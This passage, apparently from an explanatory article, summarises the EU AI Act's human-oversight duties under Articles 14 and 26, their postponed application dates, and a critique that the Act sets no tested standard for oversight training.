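- Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output".
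- Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These three duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.

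None of these articles prescribes a tested form of training or specifies how long it should last, whether it should include practice with feedback, or how to check that it worked. Nicolson and colleagues also point out that Article 14 assumes explanations will improve oversight, whereas some of their clinicians did worse with explanations. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how far it reduces harm. The Act sets no such test for training, so an employer could apparently count either a short text like the one that made Estonian students reject more correct answers or a two-hour workshop with exercises as a measure to support AI literacy.
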